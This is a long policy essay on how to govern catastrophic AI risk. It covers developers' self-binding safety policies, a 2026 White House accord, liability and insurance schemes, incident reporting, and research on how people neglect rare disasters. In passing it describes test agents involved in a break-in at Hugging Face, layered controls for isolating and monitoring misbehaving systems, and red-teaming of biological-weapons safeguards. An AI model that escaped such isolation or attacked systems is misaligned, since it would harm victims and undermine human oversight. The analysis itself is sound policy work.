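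Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In 2024, OpenAI's framework barred the release of a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and further development of one whose risk remained above "high". When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it set out no comparable procedure for deciding.

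OpenAI's clause has the clearest trigger, because it applies only after a rival has released something. But if every company only has to be somewhat more careful than the least careful one, that company largely determines the standard for the rest. Anthropic's second condition avoids this by rewarding good conduct, but it can fail when two developers both adopt it and neither has a lead. If both are careful, each is bound to stay careful, but if neither is, neither has to delay, and both are still keeping their word. The clause can therefore keep developers careful once they are, but one company must first become careful on its own, or someone must make them all do so together.

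Anthropic, the company that has done the most to develop self-binding, reaches much the same conclusion, that it works best as preparation for an outside limit. It writes in the policy that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April it added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so even where the appendix does not require it. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification. The addition makes the company's intentions clearer but creates no new duty. By version 3.4, in July, the company had twice rewritten the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize".

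The public goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 the company met one goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, and the goal was for the system to match what outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses, could find together. That is useful work, and the deadline may have helped. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

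### The White House accord

Companies have also made safety promises together. In 2024, sixteen of them said they would set risk thresholds and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the text of which is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

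The companies made four commitments:

1. They will monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls as well.
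4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company deals with them.

Banks and other regulated businesses already manage risk this way, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. One advantage over detailed technical rules, which could soon be obsolete, is that a company can change its controls as its models change, though it must still show that they work.

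The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no rules for the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods. Companies do not have to publish the results. An auditor who depends on the company's fees can still do honest work, but outsiders may have to take the company's word for what the auditor found.

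More importantly for catastrophic risk, the accord contains no risk threshold and no stopping rule. If the chief executive in the opening example had signed it, an auditor could confirm that the tests had worked as intended, and the board committee would read that the chance of disaster was one in a thousand. But the committee would have no standard in the four commitments for judging whether that was too high.

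Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the accord may still be enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might punish a developer that broke a public promise. That would give companies a reason to keep their promises without a new licensing system.

Such a case would be easiest to bring over a plainly false claim, such as a company saying it had hired an auditor. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, since nobody has defined the word. Londono asks who would decide whether controls were robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. A new developer that never signed the accord would also have broken no promise. The accord sets no limits on enforcement, so Londono fears that the executive could impose sanctions on companies with little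 justification, including export controls that amount to a ban.

Even successful enforcement would hold companies only to what they had promised, and a company that fears the FTC can promise less. The accord may matter more as a draft for legislation. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

### Pacing the frontier

Amodei had already asked for more than the accord contains. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September 2026, he urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it, according to the Indian news agency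 ANI.

An ordinary auditor sees what the company chooses to show, and an embedded evaluator can see more. Amodei wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" so that they can examine safety practices themselves. Anthropic has since let researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without such access. But a review is less than the permanent presence Amodei described, and even an evaluator with excellent access can't stop a training run.

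On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, presented as "Part Two", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and longer if it was not satisfied by then. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. The company would use the extra weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to better protect model weights against theft. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

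This is the best evidence so far that a developer can restrain itself. Six weeks is a substantial delay when, by Amodei's account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also did this less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had new shareholders to satisfy. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading is a poor guide to the long-run cost of a pause, and other news may have moved the price, but the rise is some evidence against the assumption that investors will always punish restraint.

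The company was acting under outside pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that it faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and will decide when its safety work is good enough to end it. Amodei does not present such decisions as sufficient. In the same essay, he repeated his call for mandatory outside testing and a power to block dangerous releases, and said that power should also cover training when safety has not kept up with capabilities.

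### Learning, or a promise that does not bind

Supporters of self-binding see the revisions as a company learning, while critics see them as evidence that a company cannot bind itself with a promise it can amend. Verbeek's test, that only new information justifies reopening a settled plan, helps with some of the cases.

The longer testing interval passes fairly easily, because Anthropic had learned that short deadlines made its tests worse. But the change also removed a source of embarrassment, since Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that its latest round of tests had finished three days late. It reported other lapses, including tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk. One lesson it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility. That may well be right, but a company that just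 wanted an easier rule would have said the same.

A revision in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed its third level of security so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model's weights. The company argued that a weapons risk was more likely to come from many users getting around the safeguards than from one theft. The argument is plausible, and Anthropic recorded the change publicly. But it relaxed the requirement in the same month that it first put this level into effect, without needing any outsider's approval.

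Dropping the promise to pause does worst on this test. Anthropic had learned something about measurement and politics, but competition was the danger the promise most needed to withstand. The revision may still have been sensible, if pausing alone would have given the lead to a less careful developer. It would then show that the company had learned, but also that the promise had not bound it, since a company can be free to make a change whether or not the change is wise.

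A developer could give up some of its freedom to revise its policy and still keep most of the benefits of quick revision. For example, it could let an independent body veto any change that loosens a requirement. At Anthropic, this body could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to help keep it to its mission. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report and reject the company's choice of reviewers. The board must consult the trust when it changes the policy, but does not need the trust's consent.

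## The case for waiting for evidence and relying on liability

Some people doubt that anyone knows enough to specify now when a developer should stop, though supporters of outside limits and supporters of self-binding both assume it can be done. The doubters expect limits written before the evidence is in to target the wrong things, as Anthropic's first list of requirements did when trivial items took up most of the compliance work. They would rather learn from experience, make society better at absorbing harm, and let courts and insurers charge developers for the damage they cause.

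The fullest version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed economies over decades because people and organisations were slow to adapt to them. They borrow a list of four ways to govern a new technology from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. They think the first two suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before people use it.

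### Estimates that nobody can check

In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on estimates of extinction risk. They say a government that acts on a 10 per cent chance of extinction must be able to explain where that figure came from, and they see only three ways to produce one.

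The first way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. We can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

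A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement as the basis for estimating the risk. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong record of predicting other events) put it at 0.38 per cent. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

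Track records can't show which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. This forecaster might call a one-in-a-million risk one in a hundred, but the error barely affects the forecaster's score under the usual rules. If the floor is *ε*, it takes roughly 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts to detect the difference with a logarithmic score, and 1/*ε*⁶ with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. With a floor of 1 per cent, that is roughly a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, respectively. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says zero and is wrong, so it is safer to guess high.

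This argument is strong against putting a single extinction estimate into a cost-benefit calculation, but weaker against limits meant to prevent the smaller catastrophes that recent laws and bills also cover. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention computer worms that caused billions of dollars in damage, so estimates of the risk from cyberattacks, at least, can draw on past cases.

A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under deep uncertainty, similarly warns that "delay carries its own risks".

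Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act, and they don't want governments to do nothing. But they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. That is a fair question, because deciding who bears the burden of proof does not make waiting any safer.

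### Resilience instead of restriction

They recommend a policy of resilience, which means improving a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can get powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on publishing weights.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts restricting AI with nuclear nonproliferation. Nonproliferation was enormously expensive, but it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and adversaries can match the best models within months. To keep a capability out of circulation, a government would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models, then on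 paid access, and perhaps eventually on where researchers may travel. If its defences relied on those restrictions, one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat them all. Restrictions would also leave fewer models on the market, so a flaw in one of them would affect more of the products built on it.

Resilience relies on many separate defences. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, issued patches faster and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders knew their own systems better. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous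 materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this could be painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. They admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, because doing so requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. They therefore accept that restricting access to a new model may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

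This brings them fairly close to some supporters of outside limits. A delay of a few months is worthwhile mainly if hospitals use it to fix their software. But the argument is mostly about who can obtain a capability, so it applies less to a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it.

### How they answered the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents in September 2026 with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which they describe as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They note that the safety community largely saw the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that don't conflict with human interests.

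They also want developers to work on alignment, but would not rely on it, because a system may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Origo's *Négy módszer az ellen, hogy az AI elpusztítsa az emberiséget* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes three further layers of defence they propose. The first is for developers to control what a misbehaving system can do, by cutting it off from the internet and monitoring it in real time. The second is for defenders to use AI to detect and stop attacks. The third is for everyone to prepare for alignment and the other two layers to fail.

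The first two layers are mainly up to the developer, so somebody has to make sure it puts them in place. OpenAI had also meant to keep its test agents isolated. The four layers are sensible, but they don't settle whether an outsider should be able to stop a test when the isolation isn't good enough.

Another detail of the break-in supports the case for resilience. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use the best American models to defend itself because the Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face used Chinese models instead. The restriction hampered the victim, and it did not apply inside the company where the attack originated because it covered only released models.

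In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended keeping the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He and Kapoor had already advised policymakers to be ready to change course. A government that followed this advice would have to decide what evidence would show that a discontinuity had occurred and how it would respond, which is close to writing a stopping rule.

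Some critics reject the framework's premise. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The post still suggests that the framework's policy conclusions may be right, because if AI is abnormally powerful, it would be too dangerous for the West to slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

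### Lost innovation, China and the incumbents

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of lost innovation is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors for itself and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that officials can badly misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses, but not that they are misjudging AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. They oppose trying to stop the few people who misuse useful tools by restricting the companies that make them.

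Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a pause to erase the West's lead, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think adversaries can catch up within months. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a short delay could erase much of the lead, although a limit would then also do little to keep the capability out of Chinese hands.

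The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto also quotes, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Many Americans also suspect that rules would protect the leading companies. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission spoke of "moat digging" in September 2026. That same month, the Hindustan Times editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* argued that a slowdown combined with curbs on chip sales would keep a handful of firms dominant.

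This objection has a sound basis in economics, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales and has the lobbyists to influence how a rule is written. The objection is strongest against expensive rules that every developer must satisfy, and weakest against rules that apply only to the largest developers. But leaving the market alone may also entrench the leaders. Thayer, a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, warns in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* that without rules the country will have to accept whatever market structure emerges, as it did with social media. He calls doing nothing "a very risky gamble" and wants targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access.

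### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Liability appeals to people who distrust forecasts, because a court usually acts only after somebody has been harmed. Its great weakness is that a company can't pay for a large enough catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil accepts this and therefore argues that courts should award punitive damages for smaller harms that could easily have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it did.

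In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion gains $20 billion from a release that carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $50 trillion catastrophe. The company could not pay for $49 trillion of that harm, so an expected $49 billion would go uncompensated.

Suppose the release also carries a one in ten chance of a near miss that does $100 million of damage. To recover the missing $49 billion on average, the court must add $490 billion in punitive damages whenever the near miss happens. The company now expects to pay about $50 billion in all, the same as the expected harm to society, so it waits.

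| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | Can a $1 trillion company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $98 billion | Probably |
| 1 in 10 | $490 billion | Doubtful |
| 1 in 100 | $4.9 trillion | No |

The scheme therefore works best for dangers that usually give a warning first. If the first serious accident is likely to be the catastrophe itself, there will be no earlier case in which to charge the company.

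The court would also need the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has. If it thought the risk of catastrophe was one in ten thousand, the award in the middle row would fall to $49 billion, and the company would release the model. A near miss gives the court some evidence, since it can examine how far the accident went and what stopped it, but its estimate of the risk would still be largely a judgement. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and an award of $490 billion would be 4,900 times the compensation of $100 million.

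Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than precaution does, but they warn that victims may struggle to prove what caused their loss and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work.

### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a company, charge more for bad practices, or refuse cover. But insurance also gives the company less reason to be careful, because the insurer now pays. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout holds that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

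For example, an uninsured start-up with $5 billion in assets runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $20 billion in damage. A safeguard costing $60 million would halve the risk. The start-up can't lose more than $5 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $25 million on average, which isn't enough to justify buying it. With full insurance at a fair price, the premium would be $200 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it, so the start-up would buy the safeguard. But if the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works, it will charge the same either way. The start-up would then save nothing by buying the safeguard, so it would have even less reason to do so than when it was uninsured.

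Trout expects insurers to do the most good where other pressures on a company are weakest, as with catastrophic accidents. Customers punish a company for a faulty product, but they have less reason to care about a remote danger to strangers. He also points to the race for market share and to overconfident founders. Whether insurers would use their influence well depends on the risk, the type of insurer and the market. Critics cite cases in which insurers charged too little to win business, or settled for superficial checks.

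Trout's proposed mandate is meant to avoid these failures. The law would make the major developers buy cover for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably from a mutual, a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. This insurer would have no competitors to undercut. A developer could not meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from greater demand for AI insurance, though he states that it did not fund the research.

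Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and AI has caused no catastrophe. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, add that no one has yet imagined many of the possible disasters, so no one can assign them a probability. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 an American government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

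Trout also takes up the objection about pricing and examines how insurers have priced nuclear, terrorist, pandemic and cyber risks. Written scenarios would make the guesswork easier to inspect and criticise, but the probabilities would still be judgements. Carpenter and colleagues concede that their method can't remove the deep ambiguity.

The limit on cover may be a bigger problem than the price. At a risk of one in a thousand, a fair premium for Trout's maximum cover of $20 billion is $20 million, which would hardly influence a release worth $20 billion. The insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover. If the law made cover compulsory, a refusal would stop the developer much as a regulator does by withholding a licence, but the decision would rest with an insurer owned by the leading developers. A newcomer might reasonably object that this too protects those developers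 from competition.

### Reporting what goes wrong

Courts, insurers and legislators would make better decisions with more information about what AI systems do after release. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adverse-event reporting system like those for medicines and transport. Developers and users would send standardized reports to a government body, which could look for patterns that no single company would see. The reports could cover rare but severe failures, repeated kinds of misuse, and near misses.

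This approach would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, and let people report lesser ones voluntarily. A broad or vague duty might bring the agency more poor reports than it can handle, or encourage companies to do the minimum. Lower cost is another attraction, since licensing and auditing need expert staff from the start. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million, while Anthropic received a $4 billion investment from Amazon.

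People on most sides of the debate can support incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor list adverse-event reporting among the measures that will help however AI develops, and the Hindustan Times editorial calls for legal deadlines and disclosure of serious near misses. How much outsiders learn depends on the details of the rules. The EU AI Act already requires developers to report serious incidents, but the legal research organisation LawAI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the duty has important limits. Unless regulators interpret it according to its purpose, incidents like the one at Hugging Face may go unreported.

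Weil's proposal would also discourage reporting, because a company that may owe $490 billion for a near miss has a powerful reason not to report it, or to understate it. Lawmakers could protect companies that report promptly, but the more they reduced what a company would owe, the weaker the deterrent would be.

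## Do people neglect rare disasters until one happens?

Punitive damages and insurance premiums work only if a developer's leaders give sensible weight to a small chance of a very large bill. Many psychologists and economists doubt that people do this, and their doubts suggest a further argument for outside limits:

1. People give too little weight to rare losses that they have never experienced.
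2. The people who lead frontier developers have never experienced a catastrophe caused by AI.
3. They will therefore give that risk too little weight when they decide about training, use and release.
4. So somebody outside the company should fix limits on those decisions before the first catastrophe.

The argument in this section assumes that the chief executive misjudges the risk and would choose differently after weighing it properly. In the argument about incentives, the chief executive knows the odds and releases the model anyway, because other people would bear most of the loss. Psychologists have tested the first premise of this section's argument many times, usually with choices between simple gambles.

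### Learning the odds from experience

In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues reported an experiment with 100 students at the Technion in Israel in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Half read a description of each choice, such as one between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, with each point worth 2 cents. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each option, and could press them as often as they liked to see the outcomes before choosing once for real money.

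The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent gambled, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across the experiment's six problems, the share of students who picked the better option differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. All the differences were in the direction expected if the button-pressers gave the rare outcome too little weight, though one was too small to be statistically significant. Researchers call this pattern the description-experience gap.

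The students who pressed buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 presses, and 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the problem above, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. The students also gave more weight to recent results than to early ones.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), reanalysed more than 70,000 such choices by more than 6,000 people. They found a smaller gap than in the 2004 experiment, about 10 or 13 percentage points depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and about 7.5 points when both were risky. It was wider for rarer outcomes.

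If a developer weighs the known losses from a delay against a small chance of catastrophe, one of its options has a fairly certain outcome, so these results suggest it might well neglect the chance of catastrophe. If delay is also dangerous, perhaps because a less careful rival would take the lead, both options are risky and there is less reason to expect neglect. Either way, applying the experiments to AI requires a large extrapolation. Hertwig and colleagues counted any probability of 20 per cent or less as rare, the rarest outcome they used had a probability of 2.5 per cent, and participants could lose no more than pocket money.

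### Neglect without any mistake

People can come to neglect a rare event without reasoning badly. Suppose 100 managers each make 50 decisions, and each decision carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Each manager has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of seeing no disaster, so about 60 of them will see none and may conclude that the risk is close to zero. The other 40 will see at least one disaster in 50 decisions and would put the risk at 2 per cent or more. The average of the 100 estimates is about right, but most of the managers underestimate the risk.

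If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand, about 95 of the 100 managers would see none. A manager would need to make about 690 decisions to have an even chance of seeing one. In the first case, the 40 managers who had seen a disaster could warn the others. The leaders of frontier developers all share one history, without an AI catastrophe, so none of them can warn the others from experience.

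Small samples are the best-supported cause of the gap, but psychologists disagree about whether they explain all of it. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that they don't, replying to earlier work by Fox and Hadar, who attributed the gap to small samples. Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials in which people saw outcomes about as often as the true odds implied, and still found a gap. But among analyses that tried to measure how much weight people give to the frequencies they have seen, 12 found that people gave rare outcomes too little weight and 14 found that they gave them too much.

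Telling people the odds should help if small samples are the main problem, but they may still trust their own experience more. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents and doctors can read the same figure, but doctors have also seen many vaccinated children who were fine, so the two may disagree about whether to vaccinate. An executive who has overseen dozens of uneventful releases may likewise disagree with a safety researcher who has just read the test report. The vaccine example is also a reason not to assume that the person with less experience is right.

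### What people do with a stated one in a thousand

The chief executive in the opening example has been told the odds. The most influential account of how people use stated odds is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which can differ from the outcome's probability. They usually give small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

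In a 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman used the formula *w*(*p*) = *p*ᵞ ÷ (*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ)¹ᐟᵞ, where *p* is the stated probability and *w* is its weight. They estimated γ at 0.69 for losses. A stated 1 per cent chance of a loss then gets a weight of about 4 per cent, and a 0.1 per cent chance gets about 0.84 per cent, more than eight times the stated probability.

But Kahneman and Tversky also thought that people simplify a choice before weighing it and may round a tiny probability down to zero. Very small risks therefore get either too much weight or none, and the theory doesn't specify where the cut-off lies. Insurance experiments suggest that many people do have a cut-off. *Preference for insuring against probable small losses*, a series of laboratory studies, found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones.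 One proposed explanation is that people won't protect themselves against a loss if its probability is below some threshold.

A chief executive who rounds a one-in-a-thousand risk down to zero will release the model, and one who exaggerates the risk may release it too. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion gained from an immediate release as long as the risk was below 2 per cent, because it would bear so little of the loss. An executive who gives the risk a weight of 0.84 per cent greatly overestimates it but would still go ahead.

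### Why homeowners skip flood insurance

After a 1978 study, the economist Howard Kunreuther reported that most people are reluctant to insure against natural disasters because they believe they won't be affected. Price and likelihood played little part in most people's decisions, and he thought this was still true almost two decades later, according to the US National Science Foundation's release *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997).

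In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, the economist Justin Gallagher (2013) used a national panel of large regional floods and insurance policies in the United States. He found that the number of people with flood insurance jumped in the year after a flood and then steadily fell back. The rise was about 8 per cent and had disappeared after nine years (Insurance Journal, 2021). The price of the government's flood insurance usually changes little after a flood (American Economic Association, 2016), so the jump probably reflects a change in how people see the risk.

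The increase was a third as large in places that had not flooded but shared a television market with places that had. So people respond to disasters they have only heard about, but less strongly. Gallagher (2014) also reports that homeowners made little use of information about older floods, even though detailed risk maps summarise the danger for them. Published risk estimates therefore don't reliably make up for a lack of recent experience.

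Economists have also proposed explanations that don't involve misjudgement. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, so people often sensibly don't bother. Suppose a family thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance each year of a flood that would cost it $200,000. By that estimate, the expected loss is $20 a year, so the family won't spend a weekend studying flood maps. If the true chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $2,000 a year and the family should have looked. Frontier developers can easily afford to investigate, but nobody can tell them the true probability of an AI catastrophe.

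Homeowners may also skip insurance because somebody else would bear the loss. A family that owes most of the value of its house can default on the mortgage after a flood and leave the lender with the damage. *Understanding the role of home equity in flood insurance demand*, a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, found that the ability to default deters people from buying flood insurance. These homeowners are much like a judgment-proof company, which can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Part of what looks like neglect of rare disasters may therefore be the incentive problem that economists already use to argue for regulation.

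### Vivid risks and biased regulators

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an opposite mistake, which he calls probability neglect. When the thought of a disaster arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. They may then demand costly protection against a remote danger. Extinction caused by AI is frightening, and many people know the idea from films, so the public might overestimate its likelihood even though it has never happened.

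In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang expect the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, to cause errors in both directions. Developers and policymakers may underestimate the chance of human extinction because it has never happened, while someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate it. Their paper is a literature review, and they propose studies to test whether these biases affect people who work on AI. Trout also suspects that frontier developers are subject to availability bias and to a "winner's curse", in which the most optimistic bidder tends to win and overpay.

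The third premise is therefore shakier than the first two. Developers' leaders have never experienced an AI catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that they give the risk too little weight. Some people inside these companies do think about catastrophe, as Amodei's essays and Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction show. They may still give the risk too little weight when deciding on a particular release, but showing this would take evidence about their decisions. Companies also decide through committees and written procedures, so studies of how organisations respond to near misses are more relevant than experiments in which students press buttons.

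The fourth premise has a different weakness. The economists Kip Viscusi and Ted Gayer argue that officials share the public's biases and answer to voters who have them, so a government may write a bias into law instead of correcting it. No legislator has experienced an AI catastrophe either. If that lack of experience makes people careless about the risk, legislators will probably set the limits too loosely, or not at all.

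Legislators have some advantages over developers. They aren't trying to stay ahead of a close rival or launch a product, and they haven't overseen a long run of uneventful releases. They mostly learn about the risk from descriptions, which in the experiments led people to take rare events more seriously. But they know much less about the models, and a recent alarming hearing makes Sunstein's mistake more likely.

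### Can a rule made in advance avoid the bias?

Supporters of outside limits can reply that legislators don't need to be wiser than executives, because they write rules months or years ahead, without the pressure of the moment. This is a good answer to the problem of temptation, which is strongest just before a launch, and to the problem of haste, since legislators can take time to examine the evidence.

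Setting limits on AI developers before a catastrophe doesn't fully solve the problem of neglect. People pay the least attention to floods in years without one, when they have the most time to think. Florida homeowners bought more insurance than they needed after a disaster and too little as the memory faded, according to David Eckles of the Terry College of Business, whose study PreventionWeb describes. After each year without a loss, they concluded that they had overestimated the risk and bought less. A legislature that writes its rules in a quiet period may also underestimate the risk, and the law would then make that error binding.

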